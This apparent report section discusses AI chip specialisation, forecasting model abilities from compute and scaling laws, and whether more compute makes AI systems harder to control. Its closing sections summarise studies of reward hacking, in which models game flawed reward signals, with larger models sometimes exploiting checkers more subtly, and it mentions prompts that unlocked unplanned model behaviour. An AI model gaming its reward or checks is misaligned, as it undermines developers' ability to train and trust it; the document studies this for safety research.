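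The opposing case draws on Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that the methods that make the best use of growing compute win in the end. On this view, deep learning won fairly, because it improved whenever developers gave it more hardware. With a single standard type of chip, everyone also benefits from every improvement, and new ideas can compete on equal terms, at least if they use matrix multiplication.

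The history of language models partly supports both sides. Developers have moved from LSTMs to transformers, and from ordinary transformers to mixture-of-experts designs, without abandoning the GPU, so relying on matrix multiplication has still allowed large changes in design. But all of these designs consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so their success is little evidence about whether designs based on other operations could be developed.

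Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg recommend keeping the winning design but making it more general, much as Nvidia once made its graphics chips programmable enough for scientific work. They would build fixed circuits only for operations that take a lot of computation and rarely change, as YouTube did with its video-processing chip, and leave the rest to software.

### From general chips to a chip for one model

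Chip makers trade flexibility for speed to very different degrees. A CPU runs almost any program. A GPU also runs many kinds of program, but is fast only when it can do many similar calculations at once. Google gave up more flexibility in its first TPU to get a large gain in operations per watt. MatX, a start-up, designs chips specifically for transformers. StationLM's *Reiner Pope of MatX on accelerating AI with transformer-optimized chips* summarises an interview in which Pope said that a start-up is a better place than a large company for such a bet, because it can accept the risk of failure.

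Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, has taken this specialisation as far as possible. Its HC1 chip stores the parameters of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, permanently in its transistors. The chip therefore never fetches them from separate memory, a step that usually limits how fast a model generates text. Taalas reports more than 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. It claims this is 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200, at a tenth of the power, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026).

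| Chip | Tokens per second per user, Llama 3.1 8B | Who measured it | What it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 230 (implied by the factor of 73) | Taalas | many kinds of model |
| Cerebras | about 1,900 | Artificial Analysis | any compatible model that fits |
| Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 | Taalas | Llama 3.1 8B only |

*Hardwired*, a newsletter article from early 2026, noted that nobody had yet published an independent test of the HC1. The comparison with the H200 also favours the HC1, which stores its parameters in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers. The H200 reads 4.8 trillion bytes of memory per second, so with 16-bit parameters the roofline calculation limits it to 300 tokens a second for one user, close to the speed that Taalas's ratio implies. With 4-bit parameters, the H200's limit would rise to 1,200 tokens a second and the HC1's advantage would fall to about 14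 times. The H200 can also serve many users at once, so its total output is much higher than its speed for any one of them. Even so, a 14-fold gain in speed per user would be remarkable for a chip made with an older manufacturing process.

The trade-off is that the chip can never run another model. According to *Taalas HC1*, customers can still change the length of text the chip handles and add LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained to adjust a fixed model. A review on BestHub also reports some loss of quality from the short number formats. One HC1 holds only 8 billion parameters, so a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, would need about 84 of them. Taalas's next chip is meant for models of about 20 billion parameters, which would reduce the number to about 34.

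Such a chip is most useful to a company that needs quick answers more than the best ones. Bajic, in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, argues that delay and cost are the two main barriers to wider use of AI. As chief executive of Taalas, he has a commercial interest in that claim, but speed and low cost probably do matter more than quality for some jobs, such as sorting messages or turning speech into commands.

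In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas. It plans to combine Taalas's very specialised technology with its own flexible GPUs in complete systems (AMD, 2026). It can still sell the GPUs if customers lose interest in hardwired models.

### Chips that take years and models that last months

Models may change before a specialised chip is ready. Hooker writes that a new chip typically takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and cites an estimate that it pays for itself only if it is used for more than three years. A designer therefore has to guess what customers will want five or six years ahead. A chip begun in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, would have reached customers in 2024 and would still need buyers in 2027. Its designer could safely have assumed that models would multiply matrices, but would probably not have foreseen 4-bit arithmetic or reasoning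 models.

People in the chip industry disagree about how much of a model to build into a chip. In a 2024 article in Semiconductor Engineering, Elad Alon of the chip company Blue Cheetah warned that "the more you bake in", the greater the risk of missing the next change in AI, but he also thought fully general chips would need far too much power. Russell Klein of Siemens EDA, which sells design software, argued that a company with a specialised chip can stay ahead until its competitors have built their own, even if someone invents a better algorithm 18 months later.

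*Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) reviews several older machines that show how such bets can fail. IBM's Stretch, the first supercomputer built from transistors, was an early commercial attempt at co-design, in which engineers developed the processor, its instructions, the compiler and the programming methods together. It failed commercially because its targets were too ambitious, it cost too much, and delays in one part held up the others, though many of its techniques survived in later computers. IBM's next big project, System/360, took nearly the opposite approach, fixing a standard set of instructions so that the same software could run on both cheap and expensive machines.

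Control Data's STAR was too specialised for the programs people ran on it. It had powerful circuits for vectors (long lists of numbers), but was slow at everything else. If a fraction p of a program's work suits the special circuits, and these are b times as fast as before while the rest of the machine is a times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p)/a + p/b).

Suppose that 80 per cent of the work suits the special circuits. A machine that does this part 20 times as fast but everything else at half speed is only 2.3 times as fast overall. A more balanced machine, which does this part 10 times as fast and everything else twice as fast, is 5.6 times as fast overall. Seymour Cray chose this kind of balance for the Cray-1, which sold well.

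EPIC, the design behind Intel's Itanium processors, failed instead because it relied on the compiler to work out in advance which instructions could run at the same time, and compilers were not yet good enough at this. It also needed a new instruction set, so customers could not easily keep using their existing software.

These cases are weaker evidence against today's AI chips than they appear. Earlier special-purpose machines competed with ordinary processors that doubled in speed every couple of years, but that competition has faded as Moore's law has slowed. The market is also far larger now, and matrix multiplication takes up most of a neural network's running time. The lesson from EPIC is more relevant today, because a chip with poor software still sells badly, however fast it is. The main risk for a chip tied to a single model is that the model becomes outdated. Llama 3.1 8B was already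 about a year and a half old when Taalas announced its results in February 2026.

### What lock-in means for forecasts

If chips take years to design and stay in use for years, the models of the next few years will probably suit the chips companies are buying now. A forecaster can be fairly confident that most leading models in 2028 will still spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. The record since AlexNet supports this, as does the amount of money companies have already committed to chips designed for that work.

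But someone who had correctly predicted in 2016 that GPUs would dominate for ten years would still have known almost nothing about what language models would be able to do. The change from LSTMs to transformers, which accounts for the largest single gain in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, took place on GPUs. Reasoning models also came from new training methods on existing kinds of chip.

Lock-in could also hide a large gain, because no trend line based on current models will show a neglected idea that is much better than the transformer but runs badly on GPUs, if one exists. The 2012 jump in image recognition is a precedent, but it was unusual because suitable chips were already on sale in large numbers. If an idea needed a new kind of chip, forecasters would probably have two or three years' notice while someone designed and built the chip.

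Unexpected progress could come sooner from an idea that runs well on the chips already installed. *Hardware hedging*, a note on Gwern's website, considers a breakthrough that lets models search through many possible lines of reasoning, as game-playing programs search through moves. Owners of large GPU data centres might then have paid perhaps 20 per cent more than they needed to, but their hardware would still be useful, and models could become much more capable as soon as they received more compute. So the hardware lottery may slow ideas that need new chips, but it does little to prevent sudden progress from ideas that don't.

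It is hard to say how likely either kind of surprise is. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg cite MIT data on algorithms whose running time grows with the square of the problem's size, as attention's does with the length of the text. About 0.5 per cent of these algorithms a year were replaced by versions whose running time grows only in proportion to size. If attention were typical, the chance of an equally good replacement of this kind within ten years would be about 5 per cent. The true chance could be much higher because so many researchers are looking for one, or lower because they have already tried the obvious methods.

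### Using AI to shorten the cycle

The gap between chips and models would matter less if chips took less time to design. Taalas has shortened the process by changing only two of its chip's more than 100 layers from one model to the next, according to SiliconANGLE. The company says it can have a new design ready for the factory in about two months, though manufacturing may add to that. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* links this fast cycle to AI agents that are making chip design cheaper. But Taalas's speed comes largely from reusing the same layout, which would not help a company designing a new GPU.

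Chen and colleagues want to use AI at every stage of chip design, which they argue will require language models specialised for circuits, and open data to train and test them. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg suggest using AI to search for chips and algorithms that work well together, including ones that no current product supports. But a search that scores candidates only on today's models would tend to find slightly better versions of today's chips.

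Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is one of the best-known attempts to use AI for this work. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions are then changed further. Google reported that AlphaEvolve found better rules for dividing up large matrix multiplications on the TPUs that train its Gemini models. The matrix multiplication kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average than with the rules Google's engineers had written, and total training time fell by 1 per cent. These figures are consistent if the kernel had been taking about 5 per cent of the training time. AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel on a GPU about 32 per cent faster than code that a compiler had already optimised.

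AlphaEvolve contributed less to chip design. It removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, and Google's designers confirmed that the new circuit was correct. But ordinary design software used later in the process independently found the same saving. Google chose the tasks and measured all of these results itself.

Ding and Shang's automated search produced a similarly modest gain of 7.5 per cent on a real Nvidia chip. Gains of this size are valuable to a company that spends billions on computing, but they do not come close to eliminating the years it takes to develop a chip.

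Automatic kernel writing may do more for unusual ideas than for mature ones. Experts have spent years on the kernels that transformers use, while the inventor of something like a capsule network may have no fast kernel. If AI can write a decent one in a few days, more unusual ideas will get a fair test on existing chips. But a kernel can't add circuits that a chip lacks, so an idea that needs different hardware would still have to wait for that hardware to be built.

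## How well behaviour can be predicted from compute

Trends in chips and spending give a fair idea of how much compute developers will have in a few years, but predicting what the models trained with it will do is harder. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers can predict a large model's overall performance from the resources they put into it, but can't predict its specific abilities.

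The team, from the AI company Anthropic, compared this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to forecast than any one day. A model's loss is an average over an enormous range of text, and any single skill affects only a tiny part of that text. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a three-digit sum. If a larger model learns to add, and its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0, its average loss falls by only 0.000005, which is too small to notice on a scaling curve.

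GPT-3's ability to add improved fairly abruptly with size. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit sums right, the 13-billion version got 8 per cent, and the 175-billion version got 80 per cent. DeepMind's model Gopher made a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, and the full 280-billion version scored 60 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues think the predictable gains from scale encourage companies to pay for larger models, while the unpredictable jumps in particular abilities make it hard to foresee the consequences of releasing them.

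### Forecasting a model's loss

Compute has predicted overall performance well so far. Bengio and colleagues report that this relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. They also stress that scaling laws are patterns in past results and may break down at levels of compute that nobody has tried.

Developers use the same laws to decide how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. The Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind derived from more than 400 training runs, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. At six FLOP per parameter per token, a developer with a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP should then train a model with about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens.

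Other researchers had criticised the rule for its wide error margins and its disagreement with earlier work. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts DeepMind listed for all 50 models differed, by up to 15.2 per cent, from those a standard formula gives for models of the same dimensions. But when they refitted the law with three different sets of parameter counts, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed at about 20 each time.

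They then added deliberate errors to the parameter counts to see what would break the rule. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio, but the ratio stayed constant as the budget grew. Adding a fixed number to every count, or subtracting one, made the best ratio drift as the budget grew, because 40 million extra parameters nearly double the smallest model but barely affect one with 16 billion. The exponent for model size ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, depending on the number used. Researchers introduce this kind of discrepancy in practice when some count the parameters that represent the vocabulary and others don't, which partly explains why DeepMind and Kaplan's team reached different conclusions.

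This makes DeepMind's analysis more credible, but it reuses the old training runs, so it doesn't test whether the rule holds for today's much larger ones. The rule also leaves out the cost of running the model after training. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, probably because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run than a large one.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of models with 268 million. They also trained the larger models on more text, so these took about 60 times as much compute as the largest test models. The prediction was accurate, but only after they had tried 256 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size. With 64 combinations the law was imprecise, and with 16 or fewer they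 could not fit one reliably.

Small models need a lot of tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a handful of settings will tend to underestimate how well small models can perform and get the slope of the curve wrong. Trying many more settings is practical, because one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

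Longer extrapolations are much less reliable, mainly because small runs say little about the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Take two curves that might both fit the same data, with C as a multiple of the smallest run's compute:

L = 1.5 + 1.5/C^0.05 and L = 2.0 + 1.0/C^0.08.

The two curves differ by less than 0.01 from C = 1 to C = 100. At C = 1 billion they give losses of 2.03 and 2.19, and on the first curve a developer would reach 2.19 with about 180 times less compute. Lourie and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared two ways of arranging the layers in a transformer. The design that was worse in their experiments appeared to do better at some much larger scale if they let each design have its own floor, but never did if both shared one.

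### From loss to particular tasks

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not predict how useful the model will be. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were in line with scaling laws.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often loss predicts the score on a particular task, using results on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of the tasks (39 per cent), scores improved along a simple curve as loss fell. On the other 28, scores fell as the models improved, changed direction, showed no trend, varied too much to fit a curve, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

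The trends also depended on choices that seem harmless, such as which text is used to measure loss. To compare models trained on different text, researchers measure their loss on a separate sample, called the validation set. Gadre's team had trained models on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, the C4 and RedPajama models followed the same curve when the validation set was web text. When the validation set was computer code, the C4 models seemed much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching from web text to code changed which collection looked better.

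Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues, and three of them showed clearly different trends there. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose steadily in the second study but went up and down in the first, which gave the models fewer answers to choose from. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because the models' losses were too similar.

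BoolQ is a reason to treat the 39 per cent as a rough figure. Some tasks that look irregular would probably look regular if a wider range of models were tested, and the share could be quite different for the leading models, which are far larger. Lourie and colleagues accept that better measurement may also help. For now, a forecaster has to show that a given task scales smoothly before relying on its curve.

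### Whether sudden abilities are real

Tasks on which scores stay flat and then rise sharply have caused the most argument. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. One of its examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, even at about 5×10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected that its basic design was the cause. But Google's PaLM, which has a similar design, scored well above chance at 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP, so the main thing missing had been scale.

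Some methods also help only once models reach a certain scale. Among Google's LaMDA models, asking for step-by-step reasoning improved answers to mathematical word problems only in those trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved one with 68 billion. Another team soon got the same benefit from instruction training in smaller models of a different type, so the threshold depended partly on the method.

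In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and his colleagues argued that such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. A score that gives no credit for a partly correct answer can hide steady progress. They wrote in their abstract, quoted in *Emergence* (2025), that the jumps "evaporate with different metrics or with better statistics".

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model has to get all of them right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. The table shows how this probability changes if p rises by nine percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute.

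| Training compute (FLOP) | Each step correct | All ten steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10²¹ | 59% | 0.5% |
| 10²² | 68% | 2.1% |
| 10²³ | 77% | 7.3% |
| 10²⁴ | 86% | 22.1% |
| 10²⁵ | 95% | 59.9% |

Skill at single steps improves at a constant rate, but the score for the whole task stays near zero for the first three models and then climbs steeply. On a test of 100 tasks, the first two models would probably complete none. On 10,000 tasks, they would complete about 10 and 50 respectively, enough to show the early progress. This is what Schaeffer's team meant by better statistics. A forecaster who had measured single steps in the first three models could have predicted the final score of 60 per cent.

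The same reasoning explains much of GPT-3's jump in addition. If an answer counts as correct only when all three digits are correct, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 per cent accuracy on each digit. This conversion is rough because some of the sums have four-digit answers. The improvement per digit is still large, but it is less sudden than the original scores suggest.

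This argument has limits, some of which Wei and colleagues had anticipated. On six tasks with sudden jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models while the scores stayed flat, but they could not tell from the loss at what size the scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that jumps occur on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and Word in Context, which have no partly correct answers for the scoring to miss. Scoring may still matter on these tests, because the score changes only when the right answer becomes more likely than every wrong one.

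Later work supports a position between the two sides. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the result of Schaeffer's team as applying to some of the abilities on Wei's list. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews evidence that performance on some tasks rises sharply once a model's pre-training loss falls below a certain level, and that the choice of metric does not fully explain the rise.

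People who rely on the model may still experience a jump in its usefulness even when a smoother measure shows none. A model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time is of little use to a company that needs all ten steps right, but it may become very useful if that rate rises to 60 per cent. A smoother measure also helps with forecasting only if someone picks it in advance, and people can't know which steps to measure if they don't know which ability is coming.

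### Better forecasts of task scores

If some abilities depend on loss more closely than on compute, forecasting them from loss makes sense. In their 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues relied on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. Lourie and colleagues checked this on several simple tests, including school-level science questions, and the results for both of their transformer designs fell on a single line.

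A developer can then choose the design that reaches a given loss with the least compute, without knowing what abilities come with that loss. The method doesn't predict those abilities. The correspondence between loss and abilities also doesn't hold when the training data change, and better data may account for much of recent progress. The method is therefore best suited to comparing model designs.

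The ceilings that Zhang and colleagues fitted to test scores can also serve as forecasts. At 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training compute, the ceiling is 83 per cent on an instruction-following test, 54 per cent on hard mathematics and 42 per cent on graduate-level science questions.

When one period's ceilings were applied to the next period's models, the share of models that stayed under them was off by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 points for a ceiling that ignored compute. Knowing the compute therefore helps modestly. The test covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already reached, so it doesn't show whether the ceilings hold for much larger models.

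The ceiling predicts a model's potential better than the raw model's score does. Before post-training (the stages that follow pre-training, such as reinforcement learning), models with more compute often scored lower than models with less. Raw models were already close to the ceiling on tests of knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. A developer who tests a model straight after pre-training could therefore badly underestimate what it will be able to do.

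Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to make the forecasts instead of looking for a formula. It learned from the records of 144 training runs, each scored on 66 tasks. For a new run, it receives the scores from the first fifth of training and the probability that the model gives to each word in a sample of text. The individual probabilities help because two models can have the same average loss for different reasons. One may give every word a fairly high probability, while the other gives most words a very high probability and the rest a very low one.

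The network's forecasts for the remaining four-fifths of training were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. A standard S-shaped curve, fitted separately to each task, was off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss. The network correctly predicted which of two training set-ups would end up with the better score 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 64 per cent for the curve. The ranges it gave for its forecasts were meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time and did so 77.6 per cent of the time.

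The network was trained on models with up to a billion parameters but still gave the best forecasts for models with up to 12 billion, including one that was not an ordinary transformer. The S-shaped curve's error was about four times as large on these unfamiliar models as on familiar ones. This is the most impressive of the recent results, but the network needs data from the first fifth of the run it is forecasting. It could help a developer decide whether to stop a run early, but it can't yet be used to predict, before training begins, what a model ten times as large will do.

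### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers now also put extra compute into reinforcement learning and into longer reasoning at the time of use, and the laws for pre-training don't cover either. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to find out whether reinforcement learning follows a law of its own. They settled on an S-shaped curve, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives as

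R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the model's success rate after C units of compute, R₀ is its rate at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent, has a ceiling of 60 per cent, and reaches the halfway point after 10,000 chip-hours, with B = 1. It will be at 40 per cent after 10,000 chip-hours, 56 per cent after 100,000, and just under 60 per cent after a million. The last tenfold increase in compute adds less than 4 percentage points unless the developer also raises the ceiling.

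Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by training a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 chip-hours. Its results closely followed the curve they had extended from an earlier point, and its scores on a separate mathematics competition also improved steadily. A larger mixture-of-experts model matched the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Letting models reason at greater length raised the performance they could eventually reach but slowed progress at first, so a developer who compares two methods after a short run may choose the one that ends up worse.

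These results make reinforcement learning look about as predictable as pre-training, at least for one well-tuned method on problems whose answers a computer can check. But improving a model this way still takes a lot of compute. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Each covered roughly a hundredfold increase in compute, although OpenAI didn't give the actual amounts. Over that range, the score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent as inference compute increased, and from about 33 to 66 per cent as reinforcement learning compute increased.

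Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about 30 points for inference and 16 or 17 for reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent through reinforcement learning alone would take about 4,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 showed a similar rate, with a rise from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase.

Increasing reinforcement learning added little to total training compute at first because developers had used so little of it. If it takes 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, ten times as much raises the total by only about 9 per cent. Once it takes as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. By the rates in OpenAI's charts, a company could get about the same improvement from ten times the reinforcement learning as from letting the model write three times as many tokens. The more answers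 the company has to pay for, the better it is to choose the extra reinforcement learning.

The two kinds of compute are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning helps partly by teaching a model to make good use of longer reasoning. The rates also come from one company and one kind of problem, and a score that rises 30 points with each tenfold increase in compute soon reaches its maximum. The rates are probably more useful for comparing how much compute each method needs for the same gain than for predicting how far either method can go.

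The more lasting difficulty for forecasting is that a finished model no longer has a single level of ability. The same model might score 20 or 80 per cent on a test depending on how much compute it uses to answer, so a forecast based on training compute also has to specify the inference budget.

### Predicting ability and predicting conduct

All of these methods predict ability, which is how well a model can do a task when it tries. Conduct is what the model does in use, including whether it follows instructions, misleads people or takes actions that nobody asked for. A forecast of ability can rule out some conduct, since a model that can't write working code can't write its own program to break into a computer. But it doesn't show how often, or in what circumstances, a model will use an ability it has.

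Wei and colleagues list recognising toxic comments as an ability that appeared in Gopher at 7.1 billion parameters. A model with this ability could use it to avoid writing toxic comments or to write them more effectively. Developers can also train two copies of the same base model so that one refuses a dangerous request and the other carries it out. Both copies have the same pre-training compute and loss, so neither measure can explain the difference.

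Tests of conduct are also harder to design because people can type anything into a language model. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found that the right prompts could get it to discuss any subject, which gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do. The makers had not planned for this, although the abilities were already in the model.

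Rare behaviour is also hard to predict because tests can easily miss it. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 100,000. A developer who tests it in 10,000 typical conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the harmful behaviour. If the model has 10 million conversations a day after release, the behaviour will occur about 100 times a day.

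## Whether more compute makes systems harder to control

A more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong, but it may also go wrong less often. Researchers have found evidence of both. Whether extra compute makes a system harder to control depends largely on how developers use it. They can build a larger model, run more reinforcement learning, let the model reason for longer, or build better systems for supervising it.

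### Following instructions

Developers and users control a model mainly by telling it what to do. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested whether larger models follow instructions that go against their usual behavior. They asked five of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, for a wrong answer to an exam question, the opposite of a review's sentiment, or twice the answer to a sum. They then counted how often each model gave the ordinary answer anyway, using only questions it had answered correctly when asked normally. Without that restriction, a model that couldn't answer a question correctly could have seemed to follow the instruction just by getting it wrong.

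On reading questions for schoolchildren, the smallest model failed to follow the instruction 95.7 per cent of the time and the largest 4.2 per cent. On science questions, the rate fell from 79.8 to 0.5 per cent. The models share a design and a post-training recipe, so size probably explains the difference. But on one set of arithmetic problems, the 27-billion-parameter model failed to follow the instruction more often than the 9-billion-parameter one, even though it was better at the arithmetic.

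These instructions were only a sentence long, but *IFHierBench* (2026) tests leading models on rules nested inside other rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 satisfied every rule in 86.7 per cent of prompts without nesting, 49.3 per cent with one level of nesting and 35.3 per cent with three. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 78.7 per cent without nesting to 22.7 per cent with three levels, where no other model scored above 6 per cent. The strongest models did much better than the rest, as the hopeful view predicts, but they still broke at least one rule in most of the harder prompts.

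AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, also have to prioritise instructions from different sources. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) raised the number of priority levels from 6 to 12 and added as many as 11 conflicts between instructions, while keeping constant the number of instructions the model had to carry out. Accuracy fell by 6.8 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B and by 24.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model. More reasoning time seemed unlikely to solve the problem.

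### Optimising an imperfect measure

The argument that more compute makes systems harder to control starts with how developers train models. In a common method, they collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and adjust the language model so its answers score well. The reward model only approximates what people want, so an answer can score high because it is good or because the scoring is flawed.

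Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the optimisation continues. Because human judgements are expensive, they instead used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's choices, optimised a language model against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

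The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The gold score then followed the curve

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

R is the true improvement, and d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. Specifically, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α is the gain from the first small amount of optimisation, and β is the rate at which flaws in the proxy reduce that gain.

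The curve rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and then falls. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true improvement is 0.79 when keeping the best of 6 answers, peaks at 1.25 with the best of 1,400, and drops to 1.16 with the best of 60,000, although the proxy's score is still rising. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after testing values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted their later results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of d inside the brackets.

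More compute can therefore help or hurt. Extra optimisation moves the model along the curve and eventually past the peak. A larger reward model, or one trained on more comparisons, raises the peak. Enlarging the language model itself made little difference to the damage. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, with about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is only weak evidence about today's models, because it comes from two sizes a factor of five apart.

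*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed the same problem in methods that train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one in September 2026:

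true improvement ∝ √min(ln M, K).

M is the number of comparisons and K, which equals d², is the amount of optimisation. Once K reaches about ln M, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. The law comes from a simple mathematical model. In tests with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons, it explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

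Under this law, the possible improvement grows slowly with the number of comparisons because it depends on their logarithm. Collecting 3 million comparisons instead of 300,000 raises ln M from 12.6 to 14.9, which increases the possible improvement by about 9 per cent. Each extra unit of K needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons to support it, so a developer with plenty of compute can easily optimise further than its data support.

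A larger reward model doesn't guarantee safety either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, ranging from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers in which one was good and the other had been altered to exploit the scoring. The models preferred the good answer in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of pairs, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of trick. But these models came from different developers and used different data, whereas Gao and colleagues changed only the size.

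### Whether larger models exploit flaws more

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, varied model size by training four Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The flawed reward depended only on the form of the answer and favoured refusals. They then used a much larger model to judge how many of the answers were reward hacking.

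| Parameters | Answers judged to be reward hacking |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but almost all of the improvement came before 8 billion parameters. Even at 32 billion, the judge rated the model's answer after reinforcement learning below its earlier answer in 54.9 per cent of cases. Improving the reward helped more than increasing model size. When Yao and colleagues also checked answers against a reference, the largest model's hacking rate fell to 11.9 per cent, and average quality rose at every size instead of falling.

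The effect of model size also depended on the training algorithm. A more extreme test rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalised every other response. With an algorithm called DAPO, the hacking rate fell from 67.2 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 45.5 per cent at 8 billion. With another, RLOO, it stayed at 67 to 68 per cent at every size tested.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found the opposite trend. In its experiments, visible hacking appeared only once the models were large enough, and the rate reached 48 per cent at 7 billion parameters and 65 per cent at 14 billion. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families hacked at rates of 45 to 50 per cent.

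These results may not conflict. Refusing every question takes no skill, and a larger model is better able to earn the reward honestly. Other exploits require the model to understand how the checker works, which small models may be unable to do. Hacking appeared only in models that also showed signs of representing the checker. If this explanation is right, more compute will reduce crude hacks and increase sophisticated ones, which are probably harder for developers to notice.

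Reasoning before answering can lead a model to exploit a flawed reward sooner. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a bonus for any answer that contained the word "absolutely". The version that reasoned first exploited the bonus sooner, but both eventually used the word in nearly every answer.

Some reward hacking may be predictable. *SimHack* (2026) forecasts, before reinforcement learning starts, when detectable reward hacking will begin. Its forecasts carried over to other model sizes and training settings, and it correctly ranked set-ups by how soon hacking would begin. With this warning, a developer could fix the reward before training, if someone can find the flaw.

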